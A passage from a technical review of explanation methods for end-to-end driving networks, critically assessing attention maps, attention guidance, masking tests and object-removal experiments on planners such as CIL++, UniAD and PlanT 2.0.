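These results support alignment less strongly than they appear to, because the aligned versions in the table use a controller with an entropy penalty and the rationalization version doesn't. Without that penalty, strong and weak alignment score 62.2 and 64.2, so much of the improvement may come from sparser attention. In the human ratings, weak alignment beats rationalization by only five explanations out of 250.

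More importantly, both measures assess plausibility. The annotators explained what a human driver did, so a high score means that a sentence resembles what a person would say about the video. Kim and colleagues recognize that people cannot supply the controller's real reasons. An experiment could provide better evidence. If the explanation is that the car slowed for the vehicle in front, one could remove that vehicle from the video and see whether the predicted acceleration changes.

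Strong alignment ties the sentence most closely to the controller, yet it received the lowest human ratings. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where a stop sign could be, which may confuse the writing network. This may well make a more faithful explanation sound less convincing, but strong alignment scored only four explanations below rationalization, and that gap is too small to show it.

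### Comparing the maps of different controllers

A smaller controller might be easier to understand than one with a cleaner attention map. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, built a small controller on principles from biological nervous systems. Convolutional layers first reduce the camera image to a short list of features. According to co-author Grosu, in *Neural circuit policies*, the controller has 19 neurons, and 253 connections link 32 input features to the outputs. Yuan (2020) reports that the complete network is 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network, and that its controller is 970 times sparser than one built from LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer.

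The group compared the network's VisualBackProp maps with those of other networks. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says the group's networks focus on the curbside and the horizon, which he calls "highly desirable" and unique among AI systems.

VisualBackProp maps are weak evidence that the 19-neuron controller steers by the kerb. The method reads only the convolutional layers, which the controller can influence only during training. A difference between two networks' maps can show that they learned different image features, but not which features the controller uses to steer. The controller's small size is a more real advantage, because a person can follow the activity of 19 neurons. But that activity can be traced back only to 32 features from the convolutional layers, and finding out what those features represent still requires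 changing the image.

*Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (Nadella, Barua and colleagues, 2022) also compares maps by eye. Adding attention modules to a steering network reduced its mean squared error by 6.83 percent. Its saliency maps covered more of the road ahead, whereas the original network sometimes focused on only one side. One road edge may be enough to steer by, so the original map may have been correct even though the wider highlight looks better to a person.

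### Training attention towards labelled objects

Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, trained a network to attend to particular objects, whereas the methods so far let the network learn where to attend. They used CIL++, which takes images from three cameras, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs steering and acceleration. They had found its attention maps unreadable even when it drove perfectly. In one example, CIL++ correctly braked for a pedestrian, but its map showed no recognizable reason for braking.

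During training, CARLA supplied a mask for each image that marked vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within a set distance (20 m in single-lane towns and 40 m elsewhere). Porres and colleagues scaled the mask so that its values M_j added up to one, then penalized the difference between the mask and the average attention A_j in the last of the network's four transformer layers. Leaving out a small constant, the total loss is:

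Loss = action error + 10 × Σ_j M_j × log(M_j / A_j)

The network needs no masks when it drives. Porres and colleagues tested it closed-loop in CARLA, under new weather conditions. The networks trained on the 14-hour dataset also drove in a town absent from their training data. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and other infractions.

| Training data | Attention guidance | Successful routes | Driving score |
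|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | None | 41.3% | 60.5 |
| 14 hours | Accurate masks | 79.3% | 85.7 |
| 14 hours | Masks with added noise | 71.3% | 80.4 |
| 55 hours | None | 70.0% | 36.5 |
| 55 hours | Accurate masks | 73.3% | 58.2 |

The 14-hour and 55-hour results come from different towns and tests, so only rows with the same amount of data are comparable. Guidance helped most when data was scarce, raising the success rate from 16 to 65 percent with 4 hours of training data. With 55 hours, it hardly changed the success rate but reduced infractions.

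The maps also improved, which is unsurprising because the training loss rewards maps that look like the masks. Porres and colleagues say the network learned to segment the objects of interest, or mark out their shapes in the image. Segmenting objects is different from explaining a decision, because the mask gives every labelled pixel equal importance.

Suppose a parked truck covers 30 locations in the mask and a pedestrian stepping into the road covers two. The target attention is then 94 percent on the truck and 6 percent on the pedestrian. If the network is braking for the pedestrian and splits its attention equally between the two, the sum in the loss is about 0.46, so the penalty is about 4.6. The action error can't exceed 2 if steering and acceleration stay within their normal ranges, so the loss can penalize a more informative map more than the worst possible driving.

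The network can also use parts of the image that its map shows as receiving little attention. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its input to the result of its attention, and CIL++ averages the output over all locations. A location that receives no attention in the last layer therefore still contributes its own features to the average. A banner beside the road could affect the steering even if the training loss keeps it off the map.

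Porres and colleagues also tried multiplying the camera image by a predicted mask, which removes everything outside the mask before the network receives it. This network completed 66.0 percent of routes when trained on 14 hours of data, compared with 79.3 percent for the guided network. Masking gives a much stronger guarantee than guidance about what the network can use. The guided network may have done better partly because it could still use the rest of the image, but errors in the predicted masks could also explain the difference.

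### Making feature maps differ

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, changed the training loss without telling the network which objects to highlight. They started from TCP, which predicts a path and control commands from a front camera, the car's speed and navigation information. Their added loss encourages its feature maps to respond to different parts of the image:

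L_div = −Σ_ij max(s¹_ij, s²_ij, …, sⁿ_ij)

Here s^l_ij is the strength of feature map l at location (i, j), after a softmax over all locations and an adjustment for the map's average activation. If two feature maps with two locations each both have the values [0.9, 0.1], the highest values at the two locations are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1.0. If one map is [0.9, 0.1] and the other is [0.1, 0.9], the highest value at each location is 0.9, so the sum is 1.8 and the loss is lower.

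On a set of CARLA routes, the change raised TCP's driving score from 53.1 to 61.9 and its route completion from 88 to 98 percent. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, while stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn think the original network did better at stop signs only because it drove more slowly.

The result is sensitive to the weight of the added loss. Four of the six weights tested gave a driving score below the original's 53.1, and the best weight was chosen using the same set of routes. The new network also scored higher in a separate test on secret routes, by 70.7 to 58.6. That is better evidence, but different groups' versions of TCP have scored 48, 58 and 69 on that test, so training details could explain some of the difference.

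Mirzaie and Rosenhahn evaluated the maps using EigenCam, which shows the dominant patterns in the image encoder's last layer. They measured how well the highlights matched boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. Across four towns, the maps went from highlighting 6–9 percent of the boxes' area to highlighting 27–33 percent. The share of the highlighted area that fell inside the boxes stayed at 1–2 percent.

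In a single image, this would mean that the highlighted area had more than tripled. The estimate is rough because the figures are rounded averages, but the maps also covered far more of the road surface than before. The new maps may overlap with more objects mainly because they highlight more of the image. Comparing highlights of equal area would show whether the new maps are better at picking out objects.

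Even a precise match between the maps and the boxes would not show that the maps were faithful, because a parked car counts as much towards the match as one the network is braking for. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn acknowledge that not every boxed object affects the decision.

They also report correlations between the total strength of the saliency map and the steering. For the control branch, the correlation changed from −0.223 to +0.122, which they take as a sign that the new network attends to relevant cues. But positive and negative steering values only mean right and left, so a positive correlation is no better than a negative one. The square of the correlation, which gives the share of the variation in steering that saliency accounts for, fell from 5.0 to 1.5 percent, although they claim a threefold improvement. For the path branch, this share did rise, from 0.4 to 3.5 percent.

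### Better driving or a more pleasing map

The main evidence for guidance comes from the closed-loop results for CIL++. Porres and colleagues kept the network's design and changed only the training loss, so the large improvement with 14 hours of data shows that guidance affected how the network drove. A network trained on a few hours of recordings can easily learn accidental cues, such as a building near a bend. Directing its attention to vehicles and lane markings could reduce this problem. If so, guidance may make the map more faithful by making the network use the cues the map shows.

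The network may instead drive better because learning to mark vehicles and pedestrians improves its image features, just as training it to label objects might. The attention map would then be a useful by-product that shows where the objects are, but the network could still steer or brake for other reasons.

Guidance also removes much of the reason for inspecting the map. An odd highlight on an unguided map can alert an engineer to a cue that the network shouldn't be using. A guided network has learned to avoid such highlights, so its map will probably look sensible whether or not the network still uses the bad cue. Guidance is still attractive for improving a driving network when data is scarce, but the resulting maps are weak evidence for debugging or investigating an accident.

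An experiment in CARLA could help settle which explanation is right. One would remove each vehicle and pedestrian in turn from the same scenes and measure how the steering and acceleration change for CIL++ with and without guidance. If the guided network's attention predicted these changes better, its map would be more faithful. One could also train a third network with masks from the wrong images. If it drove as well as the properly guided one, the benefit of guidance would have little to do with the objects on the map.

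## Masking camera regions in planners that output a trajectory

Kim and Canny could measure the effect of blanking part of an image by comparing two steering values. A planner such as UniAD takes six camera views and outputs a trajectory, so anyone who masks part of its input has to choose how to measure the change in the trajectory and search six views for the cause.

### Measuring a change of plan

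Yang and colleagues measure the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences in position) between the planner's plans for the complete and masked images. Because both plans come from the planner, the human driver's choices don't affect the result, unlike in Kim and Canny's filter.

However, the distance does not show the direction of the change. *ActiveAD* (2024) describes the usual scoring on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, which covers six time steps over three seconds. If masking a region moves all six positions by 1 m, the distance is the same whether the car would be 1 m to the side, possibly in a cyclist's way, or 1 m further back in its lane. Measuring the change along the path separately from the change across it would be more useful for investigating why a car braked.

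Masking an object in one camera view may also leave it visible in another, as when a van beside the car appears in both. For this reason, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* masks an object in every view and frame where it appears.

The views are not equally important. *Off the Rails* (2026) altered the pixels of one camera at a time to do the most damage. Altering the front view cut the driving scores of several planners by 47 to 74 percent, while altering a side view cut them by 7 to 51 percent. These are worst cases, so they show how much a view can affect the plan, which may be far more than it normally does. Instead of altering images, *SV-WAM* (2026) trained otherwise identical planners with different numbers of cameras. The planner with all six views scored best, so the extra cameras seem to provide useful information.

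### Insertion and deletion tests

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that have become the most popular way to score such maps. The deletion test removes regions from the image one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and tracks the output. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the resulting curve, roughly the average output over all the steps. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, because the output drops early in the first test and recovers early in the second.

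Petsiuk and colleagues tested classifiers, which output probabilities. A plan has no probability, so its score has to be calculated from its distance to the original plan. In the invented example below, blanking the whole input moves the plan by 4 m, and a plan d metres from the original scores 1 − d/4.

The input has four regions: the car ahead, the left lane marking, the right lane marking and the sky. Blanking the car moves the planned trajectory by 2 m. The planner needs only one lane marking, so blanking either one alone has no effect, but blanking both moves the trajectory by 2 m. Blanking the sky has no effect.

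| Order in the map | Output after each deletion | Deletion score | Output after each insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, left marking, right marking, sky | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Car, sky, left marking, right marking | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Sky, left marking, right marking, car | 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |

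Masking the regions one at a time, as Kim and Canny did, would give the car an effect of 2 m and every other region an effect of zero. The markings would have the same effect as the sky, so the resulting map could easily have the order shown in the middle row.

### A search over six views

Yang and colleagues build their map by searching for regions that do well on both kinds of test:

1. Divide all six images into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour, and put them in a single pool.
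2. Merge neighbouring patches into groups.
3. Select the group that raises the objective F the most, then the group that raises it most in combination with the first, and so on.
4. Rank the patches inside each group in the same way, with all the higher-ranked groups already selected.
5. Give each patch an importance equal to the rise in F when the search added it.

For a set of regions S, the objective is:

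F(S) = −λ_suf × d(only S kept) + λ_nec × d(S removed)

Here d is the distance from the original plan, and the two λ coefficients balance the terms. The first term rewards regions that are sufficient to reproduce the plan, and the second rewards regions that are necessary for it.

Using both terms largely solves the problem of the lane markings. With both coefficients set to 1, F is −4 when no regions are selected. Adding the car raises it by 4, to −2 + 2 = 0. Adding the left marking restores the original plan and raises F by 2. Adding the right marking raises it by another 2, because removing all three regions leaves the planner with no marking. Adding the sky does not raise F.

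The same problem occurs with three interchangeable cues, such as two markings and a kerb. The search credits the first cue because it restores the plan, and the last because removing it leaves no cue. The middle cue gets no credit, so it scores the same as the sky.

The search is also slow, averaging 174 seconds per sample for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 (about 21 minutes) for UniAD. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out live monitoring.

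### Scores on a test that the search optimizes

Yang and colleagues scored their maps on 1,000 random samples from the nuScenes validation data and compared them with maps from two other methods, RISE and EAGLE. RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, blanks random parts of the input many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting output. EAGLE runs the full search without first grouping the patches.

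| Planner | Insertion: RISE | Insertion: grouped search | Insertion: EAGLE | Deletion: RISE | Deletion: grouped search | Deletion: EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.813 | 0.424 | 0.210 | 0.151 |
| UniAD | 0.735 | 0.776 | 0.876 | 0.340 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| GenAD | 0.594 | 0.778 | 0.836 | 0.252 | 0.109 | 0.082 |

The grouped search took a fifth to a quarter of EAGLE's time. On deletion, it beats RISE by a wide margin and trails EAGLE by a narrow one. Yang and colleagues say this holds on every measure, but on UniAD's insertion score the grouped search is only 0.041 above RISE and 0.100 below EAGLE. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that spread-out maps, such as those from RISE, score better on insertion, while sharp maps score better on deletion. This may be why RISE comes closer to the grouped search on insertion.

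The comparison with RISE is not very informative about faithfulness. The search maximizes the sum of F over all its steps, which is essentially the insertion and deletion curves expressed as distances. It should therefore beat RISE, which doesn't optimize for the test, and EAGLE should do better still because it searches more thoroughly. The scores show that the search works, but they are not independent evidence that it found the planner's real cues.

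A more independent test would build the map with one kind of fill for the masked regions and score it with another. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) showed that changing the fill changed how the deletion test ranked mapping methods for image classifiers. They also proved that the best method depends on the fill even when the model is a simple weighted sum of its inputs. In that case, multiplying each input by its gradient gives an optimal map if the test replaces inputs with zero, while the plain gradient is optimal if the test adds random noise.

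Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the top few regions is the same as removing all the others, so the early steps use almost blank images. A planner's response to nearly blank images from six cameras may have little to do with how it drives.

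### When a damaged image is worse than none

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that unnatural input can itself disturb a driving network. The study tested Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front image and a text description of the car's motion over the past three seconds. It measured the model's error on nuScenes recordings and its safety in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations.

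| Camera image | Trajectory error, open-loop | Safety score, closed-loop | Collisions, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Shrunk by 90 percent and enlarged again | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Features shuffled in blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

In the simulator, the model did worse with a very blurry image than with no image. Lost information can't explain this, because removing the image loses more. The blur probably misled the model, and someone reading a masking test would take that harm as evidence that the missing detail was important.

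Shuffling the image features in blocks raised the safety score by 8 percent. He et al. suggest that the model became more cautious. If so, masking a region can also raise the score, making the region look harmful even when the planner was using it correctly. The study covers only one model, which collided in most runs even with a complete image, so the effects may differ in size for models that drive better.

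Removing the image raised the open-loop error by only 7.1 percent, or about 2 cm. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a similarly small effect in the planner VAD when VAD received the car's own motion as input. A masking test on recorded data may therefore rank image regions by their share of a very small effect.

### Masks across video frames

Video input adds another kind of redundancy, because an object masked in one frame is usually visible in the next. *Interpretable Self-Attention Temporal Reasoning for Driving Behavior Understanding* (Liu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) therefore searches for a mask that covers several frames at once.

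Their networks did not drive. Each received a five-second clip of a car stopping, from recordings by the Honda Research Institute, and chose one of four reasons: a traffic light, a pedestrian, a stop sign or congestion. To map a clip, Liu and colleagues adjusted a blurring mask over 500 steps to minimize this sum:

score for the chosen reason + λ₁ × amount blurred + penalties for abrupt changes in the mask across space and time

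The resulting mask covers a small, smooth area of the camera image, and blurring that area lowers the network's confidence in its output. The time penalty discourages masks that flicker from frame to frame.

The best ordinary network gave the right reason for 83.6 percent of the test clips, but the highlights in its maps often didn't fall precisely on the light, sign or pedestrian responsible. It may have used the surroundings instead, since the layout of a junction is a good hint that a car stopped for a traffic light.

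Liu and colleagues then added self-attention layers, which moved the highlights closer to the labelled causes and raised the accuracy to 86.3 percent, a gain of about two clips in the 83-clip test set. In one clip of congestion in the rain, the highlight moved from the traffic lights to the vehicle ahead as the car approached it. This sequence is plausible, but it is the only one they scored numerically.

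Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because, they note, a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. A cue might therefore still influence the network after blurring, and the map would not highlight it. Every clip also showed a stop, so even a perfect map would show only how the network tells one kind of stop from another, not what makes a car brake.

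### Predicting risk from the maps

Yang and colleagues then asked whether they could use the maps to detect bad plans. They hypothesized that a planner that depends on very little of its input is fragile. They reduced each map to three numbers. Entropy measures how widely importance is spread over all the pixels, and spatial variance measures how widely it is spread within each view. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally it is divided among the six cameras, from 0 when all have the same share to 0.83 when one has all of it.

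They combined the three numbers in a simple statistical model for each planner. The model's score had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with trajectory error. For predicted collisions, its AUROC was 0.77 for all three planners. This means the model gives a randomly chosen sample with a predicted collision a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sample without one 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On scenes not used to fit the model, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.78.

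This is useful as a warning system but far from reliable. Of the 10 percent of samples in new scenes that the model flagged as riskiest, 40 to 42 percent were among the worst tenth for trajectory error, about four times the rate expected by chance.

Complicated scenes could produce both odd maps and bad plans. To check this, Yang and colleagues tried to predict collisions from the number and layout of visible objects, which worked much less well than using the maps, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.64. Ten further facts about the scene, such as the number of objects within 5 m, came closer when combined, with AUROCs of 0.70 for BridgeAD and 0.69 for UniAD. For GenAD, the ten combined scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, but one of them, the car's speed, scored 0.65 by itself, which suggests a fault in the comparison. Adding the maps to the ten facts raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.80,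 so the maps probably contain some information that the ten facts don't.

RISE maps gave weaker predictions, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73. This difference is better evidence for the grouped search than its insertion and deletion scores, because the search did not optimize for risk. But it does not establish that the highlighted regions caused the bad plans. The tables also orient every figure so that higher means riskier, so they don't show whether the theory is right that concentrated maps are the dangerous ones.

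### Recorded error and predicted collisions

Yang and colleagues measured risk by trajectory error and predicted collisions, neither of which involves a real or simulated crash. Trajectory error is the average distance between the plan and the path the human driver took. A predicted collision occurs when the car's outline, at any planned position, overlaps the labelled box of an obstacle in the recording.

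Trajectory error is a poor measure of danger. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a recorded path is only one driver's choice, so a planner that slows for a pedestrian earlier than that driver did gets a worse score. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training UniAD on generated dangerous scenes cut its distance from the reference path after three seconds from 16.77 to 1.99 m, but its closed-loop collision rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 percent. SparseDrive, another planner, ended up slightly further from the reference path after similar training, but its collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent.

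Predicted collisions are a more relevant measure, but the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. Ordinary recordings also contain few emergencies. *FocalAD* (2025) reports a collision rate of 0.63 percent for UniAD on nuScenes and 3.95 percent on a version with more aggressive traffic. In the closed-loop tests of *NeuroNCAP* (2024), UniAD collided in 68.7 percent of runs, even with an extra step that adjusts its plans to avoid obstacles. Nobody has shown that the three map statistics would give a useful warning in such situations.

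The maps might be more useful if the statistics accounted for which object is bright. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined predicted collisions on the nuScenes validation data. The planner had detected the object its plan would hit in 85 percent of UniAD's cases and 82 percent of GenAD's. If the map gives that object almost no importance, the planner may have detected it without using it. If the object is bright, the planner probably used it and still chose a bad path, which would need a different fix.

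## Removing objects from the scene

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta et al., 2022) describes an object-level planner and treats the vehicle with the most attention as the one most relevant to the planner's decision. Other researchers later tested this claim on its successor, PlanT 2.0, by deleting objects and measuring how the plan changed. Attention usually picked out the vehicle ahead when that vehicle affected the plan. But it often marked objects whose removal had no measurable effect, and it sometimes missed the one object whose removal changed the plan.

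### The most-attended vehicle

PlanT receives the position, heading, size and speed of each vehicle within 30 m, and the next two segments of the route. Its transformer combines this information into a summary token, a list of numbers from which a small recurrent network computes four future positions. Renz and colleagues rank the vehicles by adding up the attention weights between the summary token and each vehicle across all layers and heads (the parallel sets of weights within a layer).

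Renz and colleagues tested the ranking on the rule-based expert that PlanT had learned to imitate. To avoid collisions, this expert depends on a single vehicle at any moment, the one it identifies as the reason for braking. They used PlanT only to rank the vehicles, and the expert drove seeing only the top-ranked one. The table gives the expert's driving score as a percentage of its score when it could see all the vehicles.

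| Vehicle shown to the expert | Share of normal driving score |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the ego vehicle | 29.1% |
| The one whose removal most changed PlanCNN's plan | 82.8% |
| The one with the most attention in PlanT | 96.8% |

PlanCNN is a convolutional planner that Renz and colleagues built for comparison. It receives the same information as PlanT, drawn as an image.

The high score for attention shows that PlanT usually attends to the vehicle that a careful driver should watch. In one example, two nearby vehicles are pulling away quickly, and PlanT attends most to a more distant vehicle that it would otherwise hit. In an example where this fails, the top-ranked vehicle is close behind the ego vehicle and is irrelevant to the danger.

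However, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of any vehicle on PlanT's own output. For example, PlanT might brake because of a row of parked cars while most of its attention is on a truck crossing the road. The expert would see the truck, brake in time and get a perfect score, even though the truck didn't cause PlanT to brake.

A ranking can also score lower on this test because it is faithful. PlanCNN's ranking comes from removing vehicles, so it reflects which vehicles change PlanCNN's plan. Its lower score may only mean that PlanCNN relied on the wrong vehicles. Renz and colleagues did not apply both ranking methods to the same planner, so their results don't show whether the difference in scores comes from the planner or the ranking method.

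False highlights have little effect on the result of this test. Some vehicle always ranks first, even when none matters, but the expert can then ignore it. A vehicle also ranks first when PlanT is stopping for a red light, because its recurrent network receives the light's state directly, after the attention layers.

*Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) introduced HOIST, a set of simulated driving scenarios in which people labelled the important vehicles and pedestrians. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, Gupta and colleagues scored PlanT's attention against these labels, and the results suggest that attention can be an accurate guide to the objects that matter for safety. But the labels record what people consider important, so a good match shows that the attention is plausible, not faithful.

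Gupta and colleagues' own method is closer to a causal test because it changes how an object moves and measures the effect on the ego vehicle's driving. It matched the human labels better than the baselines did, but the study still used those labels to judge success.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers who study language models had already debated whether attention explains a network's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that it does not. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes that paper's two main experiments, then disputes its conclusion.

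In one experiment, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance. They argued that attention could not be a valid explanation if it correlated poorly with those measures. In the other, they searched for very different attention weights that left the network's output almost unchanged. For example, a network might rate a film review as positive with most of its attention on "brilliant". If it gives the same rating when most of the attention is on an actor's name, the original weights are a doubtful explanation.

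Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights one by one, and the trained network might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one, so attention could be one of several valid explanations.

Later experiments removed words instead of changing weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who deleted words in order of importance and recorded how soon the network's decision changed. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient worked better than ranking by attention alone.

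The dispute has no general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and cites the view that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task. Results from film reviews are therefore weak evidence about whether attention explains a braking decision. Removing an object from a planner's input at least avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection, because the planner computes its own attention weights for the new scene.

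### Deleting one object at a time

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran this test on PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 scenes, each a single moment from a simulated drive in one of two towns in the CARLA driving simulator. PlanT 2.0 controlled the ego vehicle, and the traffic simulator SUMO controlled the other road users. For every scene, the researchers recorded the plan, deleted one object, and ran the planner again. They repeated this for each object within the planner's range, which extends from 50 m behind the ego vehicle up to 100 m ahead.

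They define the relevance of object o as:

R_o = max(Δv_o / 2.0 m/s, ADE_o / 1.5 m)

Here Δv_o is the change in planned speed after removing the object, and ADE_o is the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if R_o is greater than 1.

If removing a car raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 m/s and moves the path by an average of 0.3 m, the speed term is 4/2.0 = 2 and the path term is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, so R is 2 and the car is relevant. Because R is the larger term, an object can count if it slows the ego vehicle, makes it change lanes, or both.

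The two divisors account for PlanT 2.0's sensitivity to the order of the list. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set each to the 99th percentile of the changes that reordering causes. This is sensible because deleting an object can also change the order of the others in the list.

This allowance is also large. If the planner moves its whole path 1 m sideways to give a cyclist more room, R is only 0.67 and the cyclist counts as irrelevant. Some of the highlights the study counts as false may therefore be on objects with a real but moderate effect. A planner that ignored list order would allow a much finer test.

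### From attention weights to a list of objects

PlanT 2.0 has a separate token for each point of its output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three ways of combining its 64 sets of attention weights into a score for each object:

- **Last** averages the eight heads in the final layer and ignores the earlier layers.
- **Sum** adds the weights from all heads and layers, as Renz and colleagues did for PlanT.
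- **Rollout** averages the heads in each layer, then multiplies the layers together to follow information that reaches the output through other tokens. Before multiplying, it adds 1 to each token's weight on itself, because a transformer layer also carries its input forward directly.

In a simplified example with two layers and one head, a car's token attends to a van's token with a weight of 0.4 in the first layer. In the second layer, an output token attends to the car with a weight of 0.5 and to the van with a weight of 0.1. All other weights are zero. Last and Sum both score the van at 0.1. Rollout adds the indirect route through the car and scores the van at 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

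Each method's final score for an object is the sum of its attention over 22 output tokens, two that set the speed and 20 that set the path. This probably ranks objects that affect only the speed too low. Suppose a car ahead receives attention of 0.30 from each speed token and 0.02 from each path token, for a score of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. A parked car that receives 0.02 from each speed token and 0.08 from each path token scores 0.04 + 1.6 = 1.64 and ranks higher. A fairer test would have compared attention from the speed tokens with changes in speed, and attention from the path tokens with changes in path.

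A rule with a threshold, β, then decides which objects attention has marked as relevant. It ranks the objects by score and divides each score by the next one down. At the first ratio greater than β, it draws a line and selects every object above it. For scores of 0.36, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.11, the ratios are 1.2, 2.5 and about 1.09:

| β | First ratio above β | Objects selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2, after the first object | 1 |
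| 2.0 | 2.5, after the second object | 2 |
| 3.0 | None | 0 |

### How often attention and removal agreed

Last had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Sum had the best recall, and Rollout had the best precision. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, this is because Sum can give an object a high score for strong attention in only a few heads, while Rollout gives higher scores to objects that receive attention throughout the network.

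The table gives the results for Sum at the thresholds where it did best on each measure, β = 1.1 for recall and β = 2.0 for precision, so no single threshold achieved both sets of figures.

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected | Precision, two objects selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
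| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

On a single-lane straight road, attention nearly always marks the relevant object if there is one. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this mainly to attention's tendency to mark the vehicle ahead. They suggest that this tendency comes from training, because PlanT 2.0 imitates a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of the object in front.

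A simple rule that always marked the vehicle ahead might therefore do just as well on these roads. The study doesn't test such a rule, so the 98.3 percent is weak evidence that an engineer can learn anything specific about PlanT 2.0 from its attention.

The same tendency can be dangerously misleading at intersections. In the scene mentioned earlier, the attention map highlights the departing vehicle ahead but not the one crossing the ego vehicle's path, so an investigator who relied on the map would examine the wrong vehicle.

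Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how clearly each measure separates relevant objects from the rest. They divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones, using only scenes in which all three attention methods had found every relevant object. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for removal than for attention. This is weaker evidence than the recall figures because the ratio depends on how the scores are scaled. Squaring every attention score, for example, would usually raise the ratio without changing the order of the objects.

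### What the selection rule does to the figures

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez take the recall of about 48 percent for two relevant objects as a sign that attention is poor at identifying several objects at once. The selection rule alone could produce much of this result. With β = 1.1, the rule selects only the top object whenever its score is more than 10 percent above the next one. If it selects one object in a scene with two relevant ones, recall cannot exceed 50 percent.

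If the rule selected exactly one object in each of these scenes, recall of 47.6 to 48.6 percent would mean that the selected object was relevant 95 to 97 percent of the time, which would be excellent. The study doesn't report how often the rule selected more than one object, so the rule's performance could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

In the paper's example of this failure, two slow vehicles block both lanes ahead. Removing either one changes the plan, but attention marks only the vehicle in the ego vehicle's own lane. Here too, the other vehicle may have ranked a close second and missed the threshold. Checking whether the two relevant objects ranked highest would have tested attention without the threshold.

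The rule is less likely to explain the misses at intersections with one relevant object, since that object only has to rank first. The rule would still miss it if the scores declined so gradually that no ratio exceeded 1.1. But in at least some of the 15 percent of misses, as in the crossing-vehicle example, attention marked the wrong object.

The precision figures also depend on how many scenes contain a relevant object. If none of the objects matters in 70 out of 100 scenes, and a method selects one object in every scene, its precision can't exceed 30 percent. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report how common such scenes are. They suggest that precision is higher at intersections because more objects there affect the plan, so the difference may be due more to the intersections than to attention.

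A false highlight still misleads the person reading the map, though, whatever its cause. On straight roads, when attention selected a single object, removing that object made no substantial difference about three times out of four. A useful map should be able to show that nothing nearby mattered. The ratio rule can do this by leaving every object unselected, but a normal heat map cannot, because it is scaled so that its brightest object is always fully bright.

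### Objects that matter only together

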